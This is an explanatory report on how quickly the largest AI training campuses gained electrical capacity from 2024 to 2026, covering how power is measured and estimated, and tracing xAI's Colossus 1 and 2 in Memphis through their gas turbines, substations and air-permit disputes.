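# How fast the largest AI training campuses powered up, 2024–2026

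## How a campus's power is defined and measured

An AI training campus is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised chips, where companies develop large AI models and often run them for customers. Chips that work on the same model exchange data constantly, so developers try to put as many as they can in one place. The electricity supply largely limits how big that place can be, and the industry describes campuses by their power rather than their floor space. In September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, the first campus of Elon Musk's company xAI, held the record for computing capacity. Its computers had about 139 megawatts available, according to *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centres. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the new leader, Colossus 2 in the same city, at 1,246 megawatts.

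### From the grid to the rack

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both measure the rate at which a site uses electricity, not the total it uses over a month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that one gigawatt serves around a million US homes.

High-voltage lines bring grid power to a substation, where transformers step the voltage down. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout from there. A network at 11,000 to 15,000 volts carries the power around the building, and another transformer lowers it to about 400 volts for the server racks. Backup generators, usually diesel, connect to this medium-voltage network. Ordinary data centres also have batteries to bridge the seconds before the generators start. A training site can do without the batteries if it regularly saves its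 progress and can resume from the last save.

Some campuses have their own power plants, mostly gas turbines, which supply the buildings without going through the public grid. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation. It can get a site running early, but nearly every such site eventually connects to the grid. The plan therefore almost always includes a substation, and the buildings can be finished before it is ready.

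The chain ends at the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard model from the chip maker Nvidia holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Liquid running through metal plates on the chips carries the heat away, and large machines outside the building release it into the air. Some of these machines are chillers, which work like refrigerators, and others are cooling towers, which evaporate water. Outsiders can estimate a campus's power only because these machines are so large.

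### IT power, facility power and draw

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs: servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and cables. The ratio between the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Multiplying that by a PUE of 1.2 gives about 1,090 MW of facility power. A PUE of 1.4 gives about 1,270 MW, which is about 180 MW more.

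Meier and colleagues cite an industry average PUE of 1.56 and a figure of 1.09 for Google's own sites. Both are averages of energy use over time, but sizing a site requires the ratio at full load, which tends to be higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default "peak PUE" of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres) and 1.4 for everyone else.

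Mixing up the two measures can shift a milestone by months. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power with the March 2026 step but did not pass 1 GW of IT power until October. Epoch AI's database gave its headline figures in facility power when it launched in November 2025 and now gives them in IT power, so a 2025 figure must be converted before being compared with one from late 2026. Site figures from here on are in IT power unless otherwise noted.

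Companies sometimes use even narrower measures. The IPO prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns xAI under the name SpaceXAI, gives the first cluster at Colossus 2 "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats this as the power of the servers alone and arrives at 239 MW of IT power. Epoch AI calculates that, for this generation of Nvidia hardware, server power is 1.53 times chip power, total IT power is 1.14 times server power, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power. The same cluster can therefore be correctly described as roughly 137 MW counting only the chips, 210 MW counting the servers, 239 MW of IT power or 335 MW of facility power.

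All of these are capacities, meaning the most power a site can use. A site's draw, the power it uses at a given moment, is lower because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. Average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, which would put New Carlisle's average at about 620 to 830 MW, given its current capacity of 1,037 MW. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the same database summary describes Colossus 2 as "drawing" 1,246 MW, which is its capacity.

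Grid operators, by contrast, count the power they can meter. The *Monthly Operational Overview* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, separates large customers that have approval to connect from those ERCOT has "observed energized", and measures the latter by their highest consumption so far. The April report (ERCOT, 2026) listed 5.9 GW in the observed group and another 3.2 GW with approval but not yet operating.

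### What "operational" can mean

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, and the software company Oracle owns the chips in them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* includes a timeline with several events that could count as the campus's starting date. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025. The developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was "live" on 30 September 2025. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had "delivered" six of the eight buildings to its customer. These events span fifteen months, and a press report could call the campus "operational" after any of them.

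Reports also use the word "operational" loosely. The New Carlisle campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), although only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. Epoch AI notes that some companies give the date when a site starts to draw power, while others give the date when a computing cluster first comes online. A finished exterior does not show that a building is operational. The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin looked complete from above in January 2026, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists it as operational only from 16 April, the date Microsoft gave.

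First power is the earliest date on which evidence suggests that AI servers were running at a campus. One working building is enough, even if the rest of the campus is still under construction, but delivered racks, a finished roof or a live substation do not count. For most sites, first power is the date of the first entry above zero in Epoch's timeline. The ramp rate is the number of megawatts a campus adds per month after that date.

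### How Epoch AI arrives at a figure

Owners seldom publish dated figures for a campus's power, so most public figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI first locates sites through company announcements, news reports, permits and older databases. Its researchers also found some by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while looking for a neighbouring part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. Seen from above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling machines outside the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby.

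The researchers then use satellite images to trace a campus's construction history. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, and show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. For some sites, the researchers also have drone video, including infrared footage that shows which roofs give off heat.

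The next step turns cooling equipment into megawatts. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating a unit's capacity to its type, floor area, number of fans and fan diameter. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The last term accounts for the heat that the cooling equipment also removes from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

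An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. Owners have often installed enough generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's power. This guide is becoming less reliable because the largest AI campuses increasingly install backup for much less than their peak load.

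Where the number and type of chips are known, there is a more direct route:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

This calculation produced the 239 MW figure for Colossus 2. The prospectus lists about 110,000 processors, or roughly 1.9 kilowatts of server power for each. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often. Nvidia sells a "superchip" that contains two AI chips, and confusing the two units makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Epoch also uses the chip data to calculate computing capacity, which it expresses in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

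Researchers compare the available estimates. For Abilene, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI delays the date until there is evidence of both. This can involve considerable judgement, as with the latest step at New Carlisle. The roofs of two buildings there were nearly complete on 23 December 2025. Epoch AI allowed one more month for the roofs, the default five months, and another four because the cooling units and generators were unfinished, which gave a date of 19 October 2026. The most recent high-resolution image of the site was from 3 June.

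### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, the true value would then be between about 710 and 1,400 MW. About one figure in five should be off by more than that, so among seven running campuses, one or two probably are.

The evidence behind the error figure is fairly thin. In the two cases where Epoch later learned a site's real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Its other predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the fit is not an independent test. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model assigns, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking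 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a case study of Colossus 1, where Epoch's cooling calculations give a wide range of 200 to 500 MW that includes the published capacity of about 300 MW.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can throw off a power estimate by more than the model's ordinary error. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. The current figure is 369 MW. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch has to rely on permits, chip data and outside reports for New Carlisle, the second-largest campus in the database.

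The timing can also be wrong. The database adds capacity a building or more at a time, so a site that fills up gradually appears to jump. Plans change after permits are filed, and new images lead to corrections. For example, the mid-2026 figures for Prometheus were considerably higher in an Epoch AI dataset from June than they are now. The database is also incomplete, so "largest" means largest known. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

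Company statements are not a safe substitute for images of the site. The Federation of American Scientists compared the two for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on the method, but anyone can inspect the images.

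### Training, serving and renting

Training builds a model by adjusting it to large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can do both, and an owner can divide a campus between them or switch from one to the other. "Training campus" therefore describes a type of site, and may not match the work done there in a given week. The mix of work affects how much power a campus draws more than it affects the campus's capacity. Meier and colleagues class the load from training as highly variable and the load from inference as moderately variable.

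The owner of the chips doesn't have to be the one using them. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at Abilene, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Amazon's at New Carlisle. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which a competitor had built for itself. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. How tenants share a site is often secret, and a campus's megawatts are at best an upper limit on the power that training any one model could use.

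### The largest campuses in late November 2026

The five largest figures below come from Epoch AI's newest summary. The others come from Epoch AI's entries for Fairwater Wisconsin and Colossus 1, and from its *Meta Hyperion*.

| Campus | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Date of latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | November 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Project Rainier), Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 19 October 2026, inferred |
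| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1 November 2026, inferred |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 30 November 2026, projected |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 14 June 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 16 April 2026 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 340 | 7 November 2025 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | Not yet running |

Together these sites have about 5.1 GW, a third of the 15.7 GW that Epoch counts across 99 data centres.

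The ranking of the largest campuses is recent and uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, 300 MW below its present figure. With an error factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 could have between 890 and 1,740 MW and New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 MW, so either could be the larger. Several of the latest capacity increases are also based on expectations. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* assumes, for the latest increase at Prometheus, that two gas plants reached full operation on schedule. Without the increases marked as inferred or projected, New Carlisle would be at 910 MW, Abilene at 618 MW and Prometheus at 471 MW.

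## xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis

Colossus 1 is now the smallest of the running campuses, but other developers have copied how it got its power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes it as the first major data centre project to rely on behind-the-meter generation. xAI moved into an empty factory, brought in gas turbines on trailers and started its computers long before the grid could supply them. The turbines had no air permits, and a local appeal over them lasted until December 2025.

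### From factory to cluster

The appliance maker Electrolux closed its Memphis plant in 2020, ten years after Tennessee helped pay for it with a $97 million grant. Electrolux left behind about 750,000 square feet of manufacturing space. According to a June 2024 report by the television station WREG, xAI approached the city in early March and wanted to be running by 1 June. An official of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, said the utility's ability to provide electricity had secured the deal. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a newsletter profile, dates xAI's lease to 22 March.

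The first work visible from above was a new road on 24 April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its first nonzero power estimate for the campus is 35 MW on 11 August, enough for 25,000 H100 chips. The estimate rises to 139 MW and 100,000 chips on 2 September, and to 278 MW and 200,000 chips by 17 February 2025. Another 30,000 newer B200 chips brought it to 340 MW on 22 July 2025. The campus had added 305 MW in just over eleven months, or about 27 MW a month.

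Capacity then fell temporarily. A satellite image from 17 September 2025 showed that some air-cooled chillers were gone and large cooling towers were going in. Epoch lowered its estimate to 268 MW, then raised it back to 340 MW on 7 November.

### What the 122 days count

On 2 September 2024, Musk wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online that weekend and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). In October, NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips, gave the same figure for building both the facility and the computer.

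Neither statement gives a start date, and two periods fit. Counting back 122 days from Musk's post leads to the first days of May, about a week after work became visible on the site. The lease also began exactly 122 days before 22 July, on 22 March, and Musk announced on 22 July that training had begun, in a post reproduced by Converge Digest. If Musk meant the second period, the count stopped well before the cluster was complete, since Epoch estimates that only a quarter of the chips were running in mid-August. By Epoch's dates, the full 100,000 were running 164 days after the lease began.

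Epoch dates the site's first power to 11 August, but given the July post, some servers were probably running three weeks earlier. Epoch's date is still the safer one because it comes with an estimate of capacity.

On either count, the 122 days exclude construction of the building. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its IPO prospectus, compares them with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison favours xAI, which started with an existing building and a large gas main. xAI installed the computers quickly, and Nvidia said training started 19 days after the first rack arrived.

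The count also omits the grid connection, which did not reach 150 MW until eight months after Musk's September post, and it may omit some of the testing. TechRadar quoted doubts at the time about how many of the chips were online, since a cluster of that size takes time to debug and xAI still had to find enough power.

The date of the expansion to 200,000 chips is also unclear. xAI says the expansion took about 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. If the count began in September, it would have ended in early December 2024. Epoch dates the expansion to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips.

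### Running ahead of the grid

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, generates most of Memphis's electricity, and the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), delivers it to customers. The industrial park could at first draw only 8 MW from a nearby substation, according to Industrial News' *TVA approves Elon Musk's controversial data centre plan for more power*. MLGW raised that to 50 MW over the summer of 2024. The upgrade cost $760,000, according to WREG.

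The first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW of IT power, or about 195 MW for the whole facility at Epoch's default PUE of 1.4. The grid could supply roughly a quarter of that.

xAI had asked for 150 MW. Supplying it required a new substation and, as MLGW (2024) explained, an upgrade to a transmission line. It also required a vote of TVA's board, which must approve any firm supply above 100 MW. The board agreed on 7 November 2024, as WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reported. TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, said that it had an obligation to serve but could set conditions, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). xAI had to install batteries and show that it could reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request.

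Gas turbines made up the difference in the meantime. Cleanview dates the first mobile generators to June 2024, and Measured AI reports up to 18 turbines that June and July. On 31 March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, counted about 35 from the air, with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. The campus then needed about 390 MW of facility power at full load, so the turbines could have supplied all of it without the grid. However, the count covers all the turbines on the site, and some may have been spares.

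### What the batteries could do

The batteries are Tesla Megapacks, container-sized units that each deliver about 2 MW and store about 3.9 MWh. Measured AI puts the number at 168 in May 2025 and more than 240 later. Cleanview found 119 in satellite images from May 2026, and the two sources' figures are hard to reconcile.

Even 168 units would hold only about 655 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 200 MW site for a little over three hours. They could not replace the turbines, but they could cover the interruptions that TVA asked for. Measured AI says the utility can cut 50% to 80% of the site's demand, perhaps four or five times a year, for two to four hours each time. Covering a four-hour, 80% cut to a 150 MW supply would take 480 megawatt-hours. xAI can also respond to a cut by running its turbines, so critics point out that the arrangement might not reduce local pollution.

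The batteries also steady the load on the turbines by supplying power when demand peaks and charging when it dips. During training, thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together, and Musk has described swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Measured AI cites Tesla field data in which, with the batteries off, such swings disturbed the generators' output and caused mechanical vibration.

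### Three substations

The second substation, number 63, went live on 1 May 2025. Four days later, MLGW (2025) reported that the new substation was supplying 142 MW and the older one 8 MW, for a total of 150 MW. xAI paid for the new substation, which cost about $35 million according to Measured AI. MLGW takes ownership once xAI has recovered the money through rebates on its bills.

Grid power could now cover almost 40% of the site's full load, up from about 13%. In *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced that the turbines for the first phase would be removed by the summer. About half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second phase until a third substation, number 22, came online in the autumn, and would then serve only as backup.

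The third substation was late, at least partly because of politics. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that xAI had requested the second 150 MW, which MLGW expected to deliver by December. The request also needed a vote by TVA's board, which lacked a quorum for most of 2025, according to Power 107's *TVA reports solid financial results, acknowledges resource plan delays*. In October, Capito (2025), who chaired the Senate committee considering new board members, noted that TVA could not approve large power loads without a quorum. The board authorised the extra power on 11 February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*.

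This casts some doubt on Epoch's estimate of a return to 340 MW on 7 November 2025, which relied on the expectation that the third substation would power the building that autumn. Without it, the site had 150 MW from the grid and at most 247 MW from the turbines the county had permitted by then. Those 397 MW could support about 284 MW of IT power at full load with a PUE of 1.4, or about 331 MW with a PUE of 1.2. All the chips could still have been running, because average draw is well below capacity, but the site had little or no margin.

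It is also unclear when the third substation began delivering power. Epoch's image from 11 February 2026 shows cables connecting it to the building, and Cleanview credits the site with the full 300 MW in May. In mid-2026, Measured AI still described the second 150 MW as approved but awaiting connection. The table compares the site's estimated power needs with its supply, in megawatts.

| Date | IT power | Facility power at PUE 1.4 | Grid supply | Turbines on site |
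|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 139 | 195 | 50 | Up to 18 reported in June and July |
| March 2025 | 278 | 389 | 50 | About 35 (421 MW) |
| May 2025 | 278 | 389 | 150 | Removal of temporary units begins |
| October 2025 | 268 | 375 | 150 | Up to 15 permitted (247 MW) |
| May 2026 | 340 | 476 | 150 to 300 | 12 (198 MW) |

With the third substation connected, the grid and the 12 remaining turbines together can just cover the site's full load. A 100 MW solar project next to the building was under construction in May 2026.

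### The permit dispute

Companies in the United States normally need an air permit before they install a power plant. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues these permits in Memphis, let xAI run its temporary turbines under an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year. The Tri-State Defender gives the limit as 364 days. The county classed the trailer-mounted turbines as "nonroad engines", according to a news summary, *NAACP, SELC Appeal Shelby County Permit for xAI Turbines in Memphis*.

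The civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice on 17 June 2025 that it intended to sue xAI over the turbines. On 2 July the county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) objected that the site was still using turbines outside the permit. Temporary turbines had therefore been running there for about a year. A unit that arrived in early June 2024 and never left would already have passed the 364-day limit.

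Two weeks later, SELC appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board on behalf of the NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green. It argued that the exemption violated the federal Clean Air Act and would let anyone "install and operate any number of new polluting turbines at any time", as Tennessee Lookout (2025) reported.

The objectors' health case began with the campus's location beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood in a part of Memphis with a long history of industrial pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help form ozone and fine particles. A speaker at the appeal hearing said the county already had an F rating for ozone. SELC called the temporary fleet the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the city. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* that xAI had operated as many as 35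 turbines for months without pollution controls.

xAI answered that the permanent plant would be the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country", in a statement carried by WREG. The permit requires catalytic equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and it limits the 15 turbines to 87.14 tons of them a year. The permit application also estimated 9.5 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a later letter about xAI's turbines in Mississippi. The first number is a legal ceiling and the second a calculation from a standard emission factor, so neither is a measurement. Neither covers the temporary turbines, which were the main subject of the complaint.

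At the hearing, xAI's lawyers cited public monitoring data to argue that local air quality had improved since the turbines arrived. They also cited a city study that had found no dangerous pollutants in Boxtown or two other districts, the Memphis Flyer reported. This is weak evidence about the turbines' effect, because air quality also changes with the weather, traffic and other industry, and it can improve across a city even while a new plant makes it worse than it would otherwise have been. The evidence does count against the strongest claims of immediate danger in the districts the city tested.

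The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on 15 December 2025, after seven hours. The county's lawyer told the board that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had advised that temporary turbines needed no permit, while xAI's lawyer called the law on them "clear as mud". The temporary turbines were gone by then, which also helped xAI. SELC complained that the board had never considered the law on the merits. The decision left both the permit for the 15 turbines and the county's exemption in place. By then xAI was running another temporary fleet for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

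### The lease to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. It would gain more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips before the end of May, according to its statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Anthropic said the capacity would serve Claude subscribers, which suggests that a site built for training now does a good deal of inference.

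The only public price is for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. It is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026). Measured AI puts the full contract at about 325,000 chips, so dividing the fee by the number of chips at Colossus 1 alone would overstate the price per chip.

The announcement can be used to check Epoch's estimates. Earlier reports added up to 230,000 chips, close to the announced "over 220,000". The power comparison depends on what Anthropic was counting. If the 300 MW were facility power, the IT power would be only about 214 MW, or less than 1 kilowatt per chip, whereas Epoch's figures for the original H100 cluster imply about 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch presumes that Anthropic meant IT power, in which case Epoch's estimate of 340 MW would be at most 13% too high. If Anthropic meant the servers alone,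 as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, Epoch's 1.14 ratio of IT power to server power would give 342 MW of IT power, almost exactly Epoch's estimate.

Both plausible readings are well within Epoch's usual error factor of 1.4. But Epoch's estimate drew on chip numbers that Musk had disclosed, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate.

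## xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started its second Memphis campus in early 2025, while the first still ran mostly on trailer-mounted turbines. It repeated the method on a larger scale, and by mid-2026 Colossus 2 had added capacity faster than any other large campus, apparently without any supply from the grid. Its electricity came from gas turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI installed those turbines without air permits, and a federal court in Mississippi is hearing a lawsuit over them.

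### From a warehouse to 946 MW

The campus grew around a warehouse of about a million square feet in Whitehaven, in the south of Memphis. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought the warehouse and 100 acres beside it on 7 March 2025, and dates the start of the project to that purchase. Work probably began slightly earlier, since Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 28 February. The sale may also have happened before 7 March, which is the date of a newspaper report on it.

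By 22 August there were 119 air-cooled chillers on the site, enough to cool about 200 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. But xAI had again started with an existing building, and the chillers were ready before the power was. In early September the turbines in Southaven were still not fully connected. On 19 October the turbines looked connected, and a battery installation beside the data centre looked complete. Epoch AI puts first power at that date, 233 days after land clearing began.

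Capacity then stayed at 239 MW for almost six months while xAI built more cooling. It rose to 490 MW on 6 April 2026 and to 946 MW on 15 June. The campus added 707 MW in just under eight months, about 90 MW a month.

Each of these steps corresponds to a cluster in a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Epoch AI quotes. GB200 and GB300 are successive generations of Nvidia hardware. The table converts server power to IT power using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14.

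| Date of step | Cluster in the prospectus | Server power (MW) | IT power added (MW) | Campus total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 | 239 | 239 |
| 6 April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 220 | 251 | 490 |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300s | Over 400 | 456 | 946 |

The evidence for the first two steps is good, because the cooling equipment in the satellite images fits the company's numbers. The June step is less certain, because the prospectus describes the last cluster as the "next phase of expansion", which is a plan, and SpaceX listed its "ability to obtain sufficient power" among the uncertainties behind its forecasts. Epoch AI checked the plan against the equipment on site and concluded that xAI had carried it out on time. The cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both somewhat below 946 MW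 but well within Epoch's usual error.

The true figure could also be higher, since the prospectus gives only minimums for the last cluster. If that cluster's chips each need 2 kilowatts of server power, as those in the second cluster do, the expansion would need 440 MW of server power and the campus total would be about 990 MW. The three clusters add up to at least 440,000 processors, whereas Cleanview gives roughly 550,000.

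A lack of money could have stopped the expansion before a lack of power did. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Colossus 2 to cost tens of billions of dollars and noted that xAI had little revenue from outside Musk's companies. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In June, SpaceX expected its public offering to raise about $74.4 billion after costs, partly to pay for more AI computing.

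### The November increase

Epoch AI raised its estimate from 946 MW to 1,246 MW between 6 November 2026 and the end of the month, but the additional servers could have started at any time since mid-June.

In August, Epoch AI expected only one more step, to 1,531 MW on 25 February 2027, when it thought a third building would be complete. The roof of that building was half finished in June. The 300 MW increase is about half what Epoch expected from the last step, so xAI may have opened part of the building early. It may also have fitted more servers into the first two. The remaining step depends on cooling as well as construction. Epoch's forecast allows for three more arrays of fans, which would raise the campus's cooling capacity to about 1,390 MW. xAI would need mobile coolers to go beyond that.

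### A power plant across the state line

The warehouse had neither a large grid connection nor a large gas pipeline. In May 2025 the Memphis utility, MLGW, was studying options for supplying the warehouse with 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not made a final request. Even the smallest option would have needed a vote by the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Greater Memphis Chamber had also said xAI would not install turbines in Memphis for the new campus. The turbines at Colossus 1, also in Memphis, were already controversial.

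In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the Tennessee border. xAI brought in its own turbines and ran medium-voltage lines from there to the data centre. Gaffney writes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the plant burns gas in Mississippi to send electricity to Tennessee.

Tesla Megapack batteries stand at the Memphis end of the lines, and xAI had added more by January 2026. They matter more here than at Colossus 1 because Colossus 2 has no grid connection, so the batteries and turbines alone have to absorb the rapid swings in the training load.

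Accounts of the first turbines differ. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven turbines of 35 MW each in operation, or 245 MW. The same month, xAI's consultant gave the state regulator a list, which the NAACP obtained through public records requests. It showed seven turbines of 16.5 MW, ten of 25 MW and only one of 35 MW. The seven that Ontiveros and colleagues reported were probably the 16.5 MW model, with a combined capacity of about 116 MW. At full load the first cluster needed about 335 MW of facility power, so it depended on the whole fleet of 18 turbines, which the consultant rated at 400.5 MW and later at 354 MW.

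A thermal image from 31 October shows at least nine of the 18 turbines running, with a combined rating of about 183 MW by the consultant's original figures. Unless the image missed some turbines, the first cluster was drawing little more than half of its capacity twelve days after Epoch's date for first power. In early November the consultant reported that all the turbines were running.

xAI rented much of this fleet from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. By September 2025 about 400 MW of Solaris's 600 MW was serving xAI, which had also placed two thirds of the company's orders. Most of the new turbines were to go to a joint venture in which xAI holds 49.9%. Solaris leased additional units from other companies to deliver sooner. It expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, but the Southaven site alone passed that total about a year earlier. In April 2026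 SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines outright.

The next table compares the campus's power needs, using Epoch's PUE of 1.4, with the temporary turbines in Southaven. The turbine figures come from the NAACP's letter, a later court filing, Cleanview and Gaffney.

| Date | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Turbines | Turbine capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 | 335 | 18 | 354 to 401 |
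| February 2026 | 239 | 335 | 27 | At least 495 |
| April 2026 | 490 | 686 | 33 or 46 | No published total |
| May to June 2026 | 946 | 1,324 | About 59 | About 1,300 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,744 | 69 (in July) | About 1,775 (in July) |

For April, opponents counted 33 turbines in aerial photographs, while the regulator later put the number at 46. With 33 turbines, the campus would have been close to the limit of its power supply. The higher count fits the April step better.

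By July 2026 the turbines could support about 1,270 MW of IT power at full load, almost exactly Epoch's November estimate, so the electricity for the latest increase was available at least four months before the estimate changed. Running at full load would leave hardly any spare turbine capacity to cover breakdowns, although average draw is lower.

On 11 March 2026 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) approved 41 permanent turbines for the site, separate from the temporary fleet: 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW, or about 1.2 GW in total. SELC, which had also fought the Memphis permit, appealed this one in April. By mid-May xAI had installed none of the 41 turbines. Together they could support only about 890 MW of IT power, less than the campus already had in June. xAI will need another source of power to replace the temporary fleet, and has ordered five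 much larger gas turbines, totaling 1.9 GW, from South Korea's Doosan Enerbility.

Cleanview found no utility power at Colossus 2 in May 2026. But the Southaven site has high-voltage lines to a nearby Tennessee Valley Authority gas plant, which might make a future connection easier.

### Was a gigawatt running in January 2026?

On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said xAI would upgrade it to 1.5 GW in April.

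A satellite image from four days earlier shows much less, with one large array of cooling fans almost complete and two more under construction. Epoch AI saw no reason to raise its estimate above 239 MW, the capacity of the first 110,000 chips. The power supply was also far too small. Southaven had 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, but nine had arrived only in December and could not start until xAI fitted pollution controls. Even at full output, all 27 could have supported only about 354 MW of IT power.

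Counting facility power instead of IT power raises the January figure to 335 MW, still a third of what Musk announced. Epoch's usual error factor of 1.4 is too small to account for the difference on either measure.

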